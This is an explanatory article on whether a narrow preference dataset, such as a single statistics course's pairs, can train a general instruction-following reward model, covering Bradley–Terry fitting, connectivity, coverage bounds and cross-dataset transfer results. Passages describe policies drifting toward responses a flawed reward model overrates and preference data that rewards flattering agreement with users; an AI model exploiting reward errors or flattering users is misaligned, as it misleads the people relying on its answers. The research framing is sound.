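# Can a Narrow Preference Dataset Train a General Reward Model for Instruction-Following?

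## Reward models, preference data and what counts as narrow

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the response. Chatbot developers use these numbers to train language models to give answers people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one.

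In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a serious effort to collect preference pairs costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A small team with access to one kind of expert would therefore like to know whether pairs from a single domain, such as student questions in one university course, can train a reward model that judges instruction-following on any topic. Instruction-following here means doing what the prompt asks, including any explicit constraints, whatever the subject.

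### From comparisons to scores

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern that most later projects follow. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The team hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on answers the contractors wrote. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on those rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

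Methods of collecting preference data vary. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of 40,476 pairs, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia used a stricter method. Three to five annotators judged each pair, either rating on a six-point scale which response was better and by how much, or rejecting both. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most and discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points. The labels in all such schemes are relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

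To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and attach a scoring head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then assume that the chance of preferring one response rises with the gap between the two scores, along a logistic curve. This is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

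P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])

Loss = −log P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs. Lambert gives an example pair in *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, the other says something vague about light and the atmosphere, and the annotator prefers the first. Suppose the untrained head scores the good answer 0.4 and the vague one 0.9. The gap is −0.5, so the model puts the chance that the annotator prefers the good answer at about 38%, and the loss is 0.97. If training then moves the scores to 1.4 and −0.1, the gap becomes 1.5, the predicted chance rises to 82% and the loss falls to 0.20. The pair's pull on the scores equals one minus the predicted chance,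 so it also falls, from 0.62 to 0.18.

Adding ten to both scores would not change the formula's result, because only the difference between them enters it, so a score of 1.4 has no meaning by itself. The labels also don't determine every difference. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the fit is guaranteed to recover preferences only for the kinds of comparison in the data.

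Developers use the reward model's scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that scored well. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty, β × KL, where KL measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. In best-of-N sampling, which is simpler, the language model stays unchanged. It writes N responses to a prompt, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Both methods depend on how the reward model ranks responses that nobody has labelled.

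### Five ways to be narrow

A preference dataset can be narrow in topic, task type, the source of its responses, the standard its annotators applied, or who those annotators were. People who call a dataset narrow usually mean its topic, and some of the older public sets are narrow in this way. Wang and colleagues list one drawn from online forums and another from software-engineering questions. Any of the other kinds of narrowness can matter as much as topic.

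Narrowness in task type is the easiest to overlook, because a dataset can cover every subject and still contain only questions. Ouyang and colleagues sorted prompts from OpenAI's customers by task and found that their two question-answering categories together made up 15%. Open-ended generation made up 45.6%, and the rest included brainstorming, rewriting, chat and summarising.

Annotators can only choose between the responses they are shown, so the source of those responses limits which preferences the labels can record. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses written to reflect different values, then had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts. In English, the models' answers clustered around secular and individualist values and matched only 41% of the human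 preferences. In 60–80% of cases, four samples from a model included no response with a traditional outlook, or none that put security first. Someone who has lost a relative and wants a reply that speaks to their faith can't choose one if every candidate is secular. Asking one model to write four responses together, with diverse values, raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

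Labelling criterion has produced the starkest failure of the five. Bai and colleagues collected two datasets, one in which workers chose the more helpful reply and one in which they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply. Reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Random guessing would give a pairwise accuracy (the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score) of around 50%, so these models had learned a preference that was reversed on the other dataset. For example, a model trained on data where the more helpful reply always wins should also give a higher score to the reply that helps with a bank robbery. The prompts also differed between the two datasets, so the labelling criterion doesn't fully explain the failure, but training on a mixture of both fixed it.

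The effect of who the annotators are is harder to isolate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether people reward responses that agree with the user. They measured how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from visitors to a public website, and −2.3% in Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang's team built with annotators from five countries. Training on the Arena votes would therefore push a reward model towards flattery in a way that training on Community Alignment would not. The two datasets also differ in prompts, responses and instructions, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the annotators. A small group's preferences can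 also match those of other annotators. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs about as often as the original contractors did.

A preference dataset can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. PRISM, an earlier public dataset, recruited a demographically balanced set of annotators and took responses from 21 models, yet Zhang and colleagues could not teach a language model traditional or security-minded preferences from it, because the candidate responses were too alike. HelpSteer3-Preference covers 14 programming languages, 13 natural languages besides English and responses from 17 models, with more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. It is about as broad as any open human-labelled dataset, but it excludes potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so a reward model can learn almost nothing from it about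 when to refuse.

### A course dataset

The following hypothetical dataset is narrow in every respect, though it resembles those from real course projects. The teaching staff of a first-year statistics course gather several thousand student questions, generate two answers to each with the same language model, and mark the better one, mainly for correctness and clarity.

Such a set has several strengths. The annotators know the material, which matters when the worse answer is fluent but contains one wrong step; Wang and colleagues had to recruit people with relevant degrees to label their science and mathematics pairs. The same standard applies to every pair, and the distinctions that matter in the course, such as that between a correct explanation of a confidence interval and the usual wrong one, recur often. A general dataset ten times the size might well be worse for training a model to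 rank answers to next year's students.

A general assistant's reward model faces a wider job. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a public test for reward models, cover six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, keeping to the point, and questions with several equally good answers. The course pairs bear on perhaps three of these. Among the judgments they never show are:

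- **Format constraints.** One instruction in RewardBench 2 is "Answer without the letter u". An accurate, lucid answer that breaks the rule should lose. In the course data, accurate and lucid answers win.
- **Refusals.** Some requests deserve a refusal and others only sound as if they do. Students asking about standard deviations supply neither.
- **Creative writing.** Correctness gives no grip on the pace or plot of a short story.
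- **Long conversations.** The right reply may depend on something the user ruled out several turns earlier. HelpSteer3-Preference has an average of 3.5 turns of context per pair; the course set has single questions.
- **Other languages.** Even the basic rule, that a reply should come in the language the user expects, never decides a pair when everything is in English.

### Why the gaps might not matter

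A reward model can draw on more than its preference pairs, because its scoring head sits on a language model already trained on a vast amount of text of many kinds, including complaints about ignored instructions. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, argue from several earlier studies that fine-tuning mostly draws out concepts a model already has and teaches few new ones. On that view, the course pairs only need to draw out the model's existing concept of instruction-following.

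The course labels fit "does what the prompt asked", but they fit other criteria equally well, such as "reads like a good textbook". The reward model probably learned both concepts in pretraining, and the preference pairs give it no basis for choosing between them.

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT could follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This is somewhat encouraging, but InstructGPT is a policy trained on varied prompts, which is very different from a reward model trained on one course.

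The base model strongly affects how a reward model performs, for better or worse. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on several base models and found that for mathematics the choice of base mattered far more than the choice of preference data. Models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat ones built on a Llama model ten times the size. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preference pairs, then had them score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions favoured words about freedom and achievement, while the Gemma versions favoured words about love and friendship. The difference persisted after training on 13,000 and 77,000 pairs, and shrank substantially only at roughly 100,000. Even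 then, a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both. Scoring one-word answers about values is very different from judging instruction-following. Still, several thousand course pairs are well below the smallest set in that experiment, so the base model will probably determine most of the reward model's judgements on anything the course does not cover, and the quality of those judgements would need to be tested.

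### Three tests of adequacy

Much of the disagreement over narrow data comes from people using "adequate" to mean different things. Three tests, each harder than the last, distinguish these meanings.

One test is to train a reward model on the course and measure its pairwise accuracy on ordinary prompts from new domains, such as cookery, law or travel. The fair comparison is with a model tuned on the new domain, since some pairs are hard for any model of that size. Clymer and colleagues divide the first model's accuracy by the second's, so 72% after transfer and 90% with the domain's own data gives 0.8.

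**Pairs where a shortcut and the instruction conflict.** A shortcut is a feature, such as length or a confident tone, that correlates with preferred responses in the training data but isn't what makes them better. On ordinary prompts, the response that follows the instruction also tends to be more fluent and helpful-looking, so a model can pass the first test by relying on the shortcut alone. Clymer and colleagues built pairs in which the shortcut and the instruction favor different responses. One of their prompts asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters and mentions a $100 reward for using them anyway. A reward model that favors following the instruction prefers the lowercase "dog".

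**One test of a reward model is whether a policy improves when trained on its scores.** For that to happen, the reward model must stay accurate on responses that training has selected for their high scores. Clymer and colleagues note that this requires good worst-case behaviour, whereas an accuracy test measures only the average. Malik and colleagues conclude from their own training runs that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for this use. For example, suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw that earns it a highly inflated score. Only about one random test pair in 500 would contain such a response, so measured accuracy would hardly change. Best-of-16 sampling would return a flawed response about 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can produce flawed responses even more often, because rewarding one makes the next more likely.

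## What theory says comparisons can determine

A preference pair constrains the difference between two scores and leaves almost every other score unconstrained. Theorists have a good answer to how much a whole dataset leaves unconstrained for simple reward models, but only a partial answer for large ones. Their results show how a reward model could fit the course data perfectly and still rank two answers to a formatting request in the wrong order.

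### Preferences the data contain

Most accounts of reward models begin by assuming that every response has a hidden quality score. Pukdee and colleagues begin with the data. They treat a preference dataset as a sample from some process that produces prompts, each with a winning and a losing response, and write P(x, y, y′) for the probability that the process produces prompt x with y beating y′. The conditional preference distribution is then

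ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

This formula gives the share of comparisons between y and y′ that y wins. If annotators would choose one explanation of a p-value over another in eight comparisons out of ten, ω is 0.8. If the process never pairs the two explanations, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the data contain no preference between them.

The same limit appears in training. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average Bradley–Terry loss equals

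constant + Z × [average of KL(ω, p) over compared pairs]

Here p is the reward model's predicted probability and Z is a fixed number. KL, the same measure as in the policy's penalty, is zero only when p equals ω. The average weights each comparison by how often it occurs. A comparison that never occurs has zero weight, so the reward model can predict anything for it without changing the loss. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to express the true preferences, training recovers ω for the comparisons that the process produces, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any others.

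A single score per response also can't express every pattern of preferences. Scores can express the preferences if the process that creates the pairs draws the winner and the loser independently once the prompt is fixed, for instance from a good generator and a bad one. Making the preferred answer by editing the rejected one breaks that condition and may produce a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce, in which case training finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when scores could express the preferences and 6.6 when they could not. Errors of that size would seldom reverse a clear preference, so the missing comparisons are probably the bigger problem for the course team.

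### The course dataset with three features

A small linear model shows how missing comparisons can affect a reward model. Suppose each answer has three features: whether it is correct, how long it is, and whether it obeys any explicit constraint in the prompt, such as a word limit. Suppose also that people's true weights on these features are (2, 0, 2), so they value correctness and compliance equally and don't care about length.

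In the course data, the correct answer is always the longer one. No student sets a constraint, so compliance never varies. Subtracting the wrong answer's features from the correct one's therefore gives (1, 1, 0) for every pair. The true score gap is 2, so annotators pick the correct answer 88% of the time.

A linear reward model has to learn three weights from these pairs, but each pair involves only the sum of the first two. Any weights whose first two entries add up to 2 fit the data equally well, with an average loss of 0.37, whether the team has a thousand pairs or a million. These weights can give different predictions for a new kind of pair. Suppose two answers to a question with a word limit are both correct, but only the shorter one obeys the limit. The feature difference is (0, −1, 1), and people would prefer the shorter answer 88% of the time.

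| Weights (correct, length, compliant) | Predicted preference for the correct answer, course pairs | Predicted preference for the compliant answer, new pair |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2), the truth | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (2, 0, −2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Ordinary training produces the weights in the middle row. Each pair moves the weights along its own feature difference, so weights that start at zero stay on the line through (1, 1, 0) and stop when the gap reaches 2. Of all the weights that fit, (1, 1, 0) has the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares. If the annotators never made a mistake, the weights would grow without limit, but their direction would be the same. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact about gradient descent to prove which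 unseen pairs a linear scoring head will eventually rank correctly.

Training attributed half of the effect of correctness to length, so the reward model picks the rule-breaking answer in the new pair about three times in four. This is worse than the even odds it would give if it had learned nothing about the pair.

Either of two additions to the data would remove the fit's reliance on length. The first is pairs in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one. These have a difference of (1, −1, 0), and together with the original pairs they force the first two weights to 2 and 0. The smallest-norm fit is then (2, 0, 0), which gives both answers in the new pair the same score. The second is pairs of equally correct answers that differ only in length, if the team labelled them by coin toss. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses such ties as a way to remove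 a shortcut. To rank the new pair correctly, the data would need some pairs that differ in compliance.

All of these additions could be about statistics. For example, a student could ask for an explanation of the central limit theorem in under 50 words, and an annotator could mark down an 80-word answer. In this model, the course data lack certain kinds of differences between answers, and adding a second topic would help only if its answers happened to differ in those ways.

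That conclusion depends on one set of weights serving every topic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that this is rarely true. In their example, the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing, so the value of cutting a hundred words depends on the task. Because observing every text is impossible, they propose a weaker requirement called latent positivity: every combination of the underlying features, including prompt features such as topic and task, must have some chance of appearing in the data. A word limit probably means much the same in statistics and cooking, so a compliance weight learned from one could serve the other. The right level of detail may differ between them, and no number of statistics pairs would reveal the difference.

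Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also describe a problem that arises when people label answers to their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask specialised questions and prefer technical answers, so their labels don't show whether the preference comes from the question or the expert. In the course set, one small group of teaching staff labels everything, so the data don't show which preferences are particular to them.

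### Imperfect correlations and the number of pairs

Real course data would be less tidy. Suppose the shorter answer is the correct one in 1% of pairs. The weights for correctness and length can then be recovered separately in principle, but only by using that 1%. In the example, estimating the difference between the two weights as precisely as their sum would take 99 times as many pairs. A set of 5,000 has only about 50 pairs in which the shorter answer is correct, even before allowing for labelling mistakes.

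Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove the general version for linear rewards with fixed features. They collect the feature differences into a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the training pairs vary in each direction, and bound the error in the fitted weights θ̂ by roughly

√[(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*)] ≤ constant × √(d / n)

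where θ* holds the true weights, d is the number of features and n the number of pairs. The error shrinks with more data, but Σ on the left means that it counts only in directions where the training pairs vary. In the course example every one of the three fitted weights is wrong, and the error by this measure is exactly zero.

Moya and colleagues describe earlier theory in which reliance on a spurious feature persists even with unlimited data. They trace this reliance to two properties of the training distribution. The feature predicts the winner on average, and it is correlated with the features that matter. Both are true of length in the course data. If the correlation is imperfect, a linear model could avoid this reliance given enough pairs and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but real labels seldom do. They analyze language models trained directly on preferences,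 but with the same logistic loss.

### Connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues turn the idea of missing comparisons into a number called connectivity. Take any two scoring functions f and g that the reward model could represent, and write Δf for the gap that f puts between two responses. In its general form,

connectivity = minimum over f and g of: [average (Δf − Δg)² on training pairs] / [average (Δf − Δg)² on test pairs]

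Low connectivity means that some pair of functions nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree substantially on the test pairs, so the training data provide little basis for choosing between them. In the course example, the true and fitted weights give identical gaps on every training pair. On the word-limit pair their gaps are 2 and −1, a squared disagreement of 9, so connectivity is 0/9 = 0, the lowest possible value. For a linear reward model, connectivity equals the smallest eigenvalue of the training pairs' covariance matrix after rescaling by that of the test pairs, so no search over functions is necessary.

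The definition of connectivity doesn't use preference labels, so a course team with a sample of the comparisons its reward model will face could estimate connectivity before paying anyone to annotate.

The number then enters a lower bound on pairwise accuracy. It assumes that the model can represent the true scores, and it holds with high probability for whichever threshold k makes the right-hand side largest:

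accuracy ≥ [share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k] − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

The first term depends on the margin, the size of the true gap between two responses. A moderate error in the estimated scores can't reverse a large gap, so pairs with clear winners are easier to rank correctly. In the second term, D is a constant, and complexity measures how flexible the reward model is relative to the number of training pairs. Complexity is usually inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Low connectivity increases the penalty.

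Some invented figures show how sharply the guarantee weakens as connectivity falls. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 1, and D times complexity is 0.01. With connectivity of 0.1, the penalty is 10 points and the bound guarantees 80% accuracy. With connectivity of 0.02, the penalty is 50 points and the bound guarantees only 40%, which is useless because guessing does better. Quadrupling the number of pairs would roughly halve that penalty and raise the guarantee to about 65%. At zero connectivity, as in the course example, extra pairs of the same kind do not help.

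Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 16 items and a small neural network, varying how good the rejected responses were. Connectivity fell sharply when the rejected responses were nearly always very poor, and also when they were nearly always very good. So a dataset can also be narrow in difficulty. If the losing answer in the course set is always very poor, the pairs contain little information about ranking two decent answers. In these experiments, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

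### Four datasets on one test

The same paper includes a test on real preference data. For each of four public datasets, the team trained a linear scoring head on 10,000 pairs, using frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An embedding is the vector a language model uses to represent a text. They then tested all four heads on the same set of pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instruction-following comparisons.

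HH-RLHF contains helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai's team at Anthropic. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety, and SHP's preferences come from votes on Reddit replies.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

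Connectivity helps explain SHP's second place. Its margins are the smallest of the four datasets, so margin alone would put it last, but its comparisons cover the differences in the test set far better than those of the two safety-heavy datasets. SHP had the highest connectivity but finished almost four points behind UltraFeedback. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to margin. The SHP-trained head put smaller gaps between responses, and small gaps are easier to reverse.

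The explanation fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to confirm it. HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger margin, yet its accuracy is no better. The margins in the table come from the trained heads, whereas the theorem concerns the true gaps, which nobody can observe. The ranking of the connectivity values is more informative than their size, which is hard to interpret. By the general definition, a dataset tested on its own distribution has a connectivity of 1, but UltraFeedback's figure is about 0.0009, presumably because of how the team scaled or estimated it.

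UltraFeedback also had the advantage that its training and test prompts came from the same source. The team made the comparison more even by relabelling the test set with Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with that model, which may have shortcuts of its own.

The table is moderately encouraging for anyone with narrow data. If we divide each head's accuracy by that of the head trained on UltraFeedback itself, as Clymer's team does, the transfer scores are 0.90 for HH-RLHF, 0.91 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.95 for SHP. Ten thousand pairs focused heavily on safety were enough to reach about three-quarters agreement on general instructions. However, all three datasets are much broader than a single course, and average accuracy on ordinary pairs is the easiest of the three tests of adequacy.

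### From scoring errors to a worse policy

Rare scoring errors can do a lot of harm once a policy trains on the scores, because the best policy under the usual training objective weights responses exponentially by score. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one.

If the starting model gives each of the two answers to the word-limit question half the time, and β is 0.5, training on the true scores would cut the rule-breaking answer's share to about 2%. Training on the fitted weights (1, 1, 0) would raise it to 88%. The policy moves towards the responses that the reward model overrates, and the course pairs contain nothing to correct this. The analysis in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same mismatch. Developers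 fit a reward model on one distribution of responses, but its errors matter on the distribution that the optimised policy produces.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage. For scores between 0 and 1, they compare a policy's value according to the reward model with its true value and prove that

|difference in value| ≤ C × √(mean squared score error on the training distribution)

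The factor C grows as the prompts the policy receives and the responses it writes differ more from the reward model's training data. C is at most the product of one term for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses.

Suppose 98% of the labelled prompts are about statistics and 2% are about everything else, while a general assistant faces the reverse, and the prompts within each group are otherwise alike. By their formula, the prompt part of C is then 6.9, so a typical score error of 0.05 in training could become an average error as large as 0.35 in use. If the labelled prompts were split evenly between the two groups, the prompt part of C would be 1.4 and the limit on the average error would be 0.07. If all the labelled prompts were about statistics, C would be infinite and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

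Best-of-16 sampling from the model that supplied the labelled responses multiplies the limit again, by up to 2.9. The limit becomes about 0.2 for the evenly mixed data and 0.99 for the statistics-heavy data, which is almost no limit on a scale from 0 to 1. Actual errors may be far smaller. Tang and colleagues also note that a developer can't compute the training error directly, because true scores can't be recovered from preference labels. But the formula shows why a small share of varied prompts could be disproportionately useful.

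Zhu and colleagues ask what coverage a dataset needs before its reward model leads to a good policy. Their condition is more lenient than covering every possible response. Let u be the average features of the best policy's responses minus those of some reference response. The quantity that has to stay small is

√[uᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ u]

where λ is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. It is small when the training pairs vary a lot in the direction that leads to the best responses. In the course example, the step from a rule-breaking answer to a compliant one lies in a direction with no variation, so the quantity grows without limit as λ shrinks.

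Even with adequate coverage, only a cautious policy benefits. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted score falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are collected. A response that annotators have seldom compared can get a high score by chance, and this policy tends to pick such responses. A pessimistic policy, which lowers each response's score according to how uncertain it is, approaches the best policy as data accumulate. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a rough substitute for this pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. The penalty protects the course team less, because it keeps the policy close to the starting model's answers to cookery questions, which the course pairs don't cover either.

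Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but they still need coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that they need the strongest form of coverage, over all the responses a policy might produce, to be sure of reaching the best policy. Reinforcement learning with a reward model has better guarantees of staying close to the starting model when coverage is partial. This theory gives a team with a narrow dataset some reason to prefer a reward model.

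The gap between accuracy and policy quality also occurs in practice. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports learned rewards that had high accuracy on held-out pairs, but policies trained on them performed very badly by the true reward.

### What a pretrained model may supply

These results all concern worst cases or reward models much simpler than real ones. Connectivity is the minimum over every pair of functions that the model could represent. As Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge, a low value means that some functions are hard to learn from the data, but the true one may not be among them. Making the model more flexible can lower connectivity but never raise it. So the guarantee for a fully fine-tuned network is no better than for a linear head, though the network won't necessarily transfer worse.

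The course example also gave the reward model three separate features and no idea how they relate. A pretrained language model might represent them quite differently. Razin and colleagues show why this matters. With the language model frozen and only the scoring head in training, one step on a pair changes the score of any other response in proportion to

h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

where h is the vector that the language model produces for a prompt and response. A pair about confidence intervals therefore raises the score of a recipe if the recipe's vector points in the same direction as the difference between the good and bad statistics answers.

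Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts asking whether a language model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Reward models with a scoring head then ranked paraphrases of these responses with 100% accuracy, compared with about 2% for models that took their score from the language model's own word probabilities. Although the team trained the whole network, not just the head, its representations evidently still grouped the responses by meaning. But a paraphrase is a much smaller change than a new subject, and the team neither expected nor found a clear advantage for the scoring head in different domains.

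Suppose that, in the course example, pretraining has merged correctness and compliance into a single feature, "does what the prompt asked", and length remains a separate feature. If the two features are equally prominent, a course pair has a difference of (1, 1) and the smallest-norm fit is again (1, 1). The word-limit pair's difference is now (1, −1), so the reward model prefers the compliant answer 50% of the time, which is better than 27% but no better than guessing. If the merged feature is twice as prominent as length, the course difference becomes (2, 1), the fit becomes (0.8, 0.4), and the reward model prefers the compliant answer 77% of the time, even though its training data contained no constraints. If length is twice as prominent as the merged feature, it prefers the compliant answer only 23% of the time.

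So the same several thousand labels could produce a reward model that transfers reasonably well or one that ranks responses backwards in new domains, depending on how the base model represents instruction-following. The theorems take that representation as given, so finding out how real base models represent it requires experiments that train on one domain and test on another.

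## Experiments that train on one domain and test on another

Most teams that have tested transfer trained a reward model on one large public dataset and evaluated it on another. These datasets are less narrow than data from a single course.

### Two early results

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained reward models on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of the news pairs, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 62.4%. Two labellers agreed with each other on 66.9% of such pairs, so the larger model was about as good a judge of news summaries as another labeller, although its training pairs came only from Reddit.

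The subject and style of the text had changed, but the labellers were still looking for a good summary. Bai's helpfulness and harmlessness models scored below chance on each other's data, where both the prompts and the labelling standard were new. Changing the labelling standard therefore probably lowers accuracy more than changing the subject does.

### Transfer between preference datasets

Most practical cases lie between these extremes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on each of six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested them on the other datasets in the same group. Within each group, the labels had the same broad aim, but the prompts, responses and labelling rules differed.

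The helpfulness group contains HelpSteer3 (17,708 training pairs), UltraFeedback (53,748 pairs, annotated by GPT-4) and Anthropic Helpful (115,396 pairs), the helpfulness part of Bai's data. The team trained some reward models on the datasets' original labels and others on labels from a smaller reward model. The models trained on original labels isolate the effect of changing domain. Their pairwise accuracies are below, with results for the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct base model before the slash and for Qwen3-8B after it.

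| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 / 65.4 | 72.6 / 71.3 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 / 69.7 | 64.7 / 63.0 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

Models trained on another dataset scored an average of 8.4 points below the model trained on pairs from the target dataset. The transfer scores range from 0.82 to 0.97 when calculated with the ratio that Clymer's team uses.

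Models transferred well to UltraFeedback but poorly to Anthropic Helpful. Those trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful did worst, with accuracy only 8 to 11 points better than guessing. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens (word fragments), compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and its prompts are more than three times as long. A model that has learned to compare long, detailed answers may struggle to choose between two-sentence chat replies. But the datasets also differ in who labelled them and how, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these causes.

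The harmlessness results look quite different. RAIL, the smallest set, has 7,862 training pairs labelled by several criteria for responsible AI.

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

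Here the average shortfall was only 2.0 points. On PKU-SafeRLHF's own test set, models trained on either of the other two datasets beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. So training on a target's own data doesn't always give the best results, and a model can sometimes learn a better rule from a small dataset than from a larger one closer to the test. The reason is unclear. The PKU test labels can't be very noisy, since an outside model's judgments match 96.5% of them. Perhaps a model can fit the PKU training pairs by learning a shortcut that works about nine times in ten.

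Harmlessness may also be easier to learn than helpfulness, since many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a dangerous answer with a safe one. If so, the helpfulness table is the better guide for the course team, whose pairs compare the quality of answers.

#### Labels from a weaker model

Le and colleagues mainly studied whether a strong model can learn from a weak one's labels. They trained a small reward model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct or Qwen3-1.7B) on half of each dataset, had it label the other half, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model on those labels. With the simplest version of this method, weak labels lowered accuracy on other datasets by about 1.2 points, averaged over both groups. Testing on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even with the original labels. A training penalty they devised reduced the loss from weak labels to 0.2 points but did little to reduce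 the loss from changing datasets.

Weak labels did worse in some transfers than the averages suggest. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 got 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful with the original labels and 54.4% with weak ones. In a few other transfers, the weak labels did slightly better than the originals. Still, a small team that can afford only cheap labels should probably worry more about where its pairs come from than about label quality.

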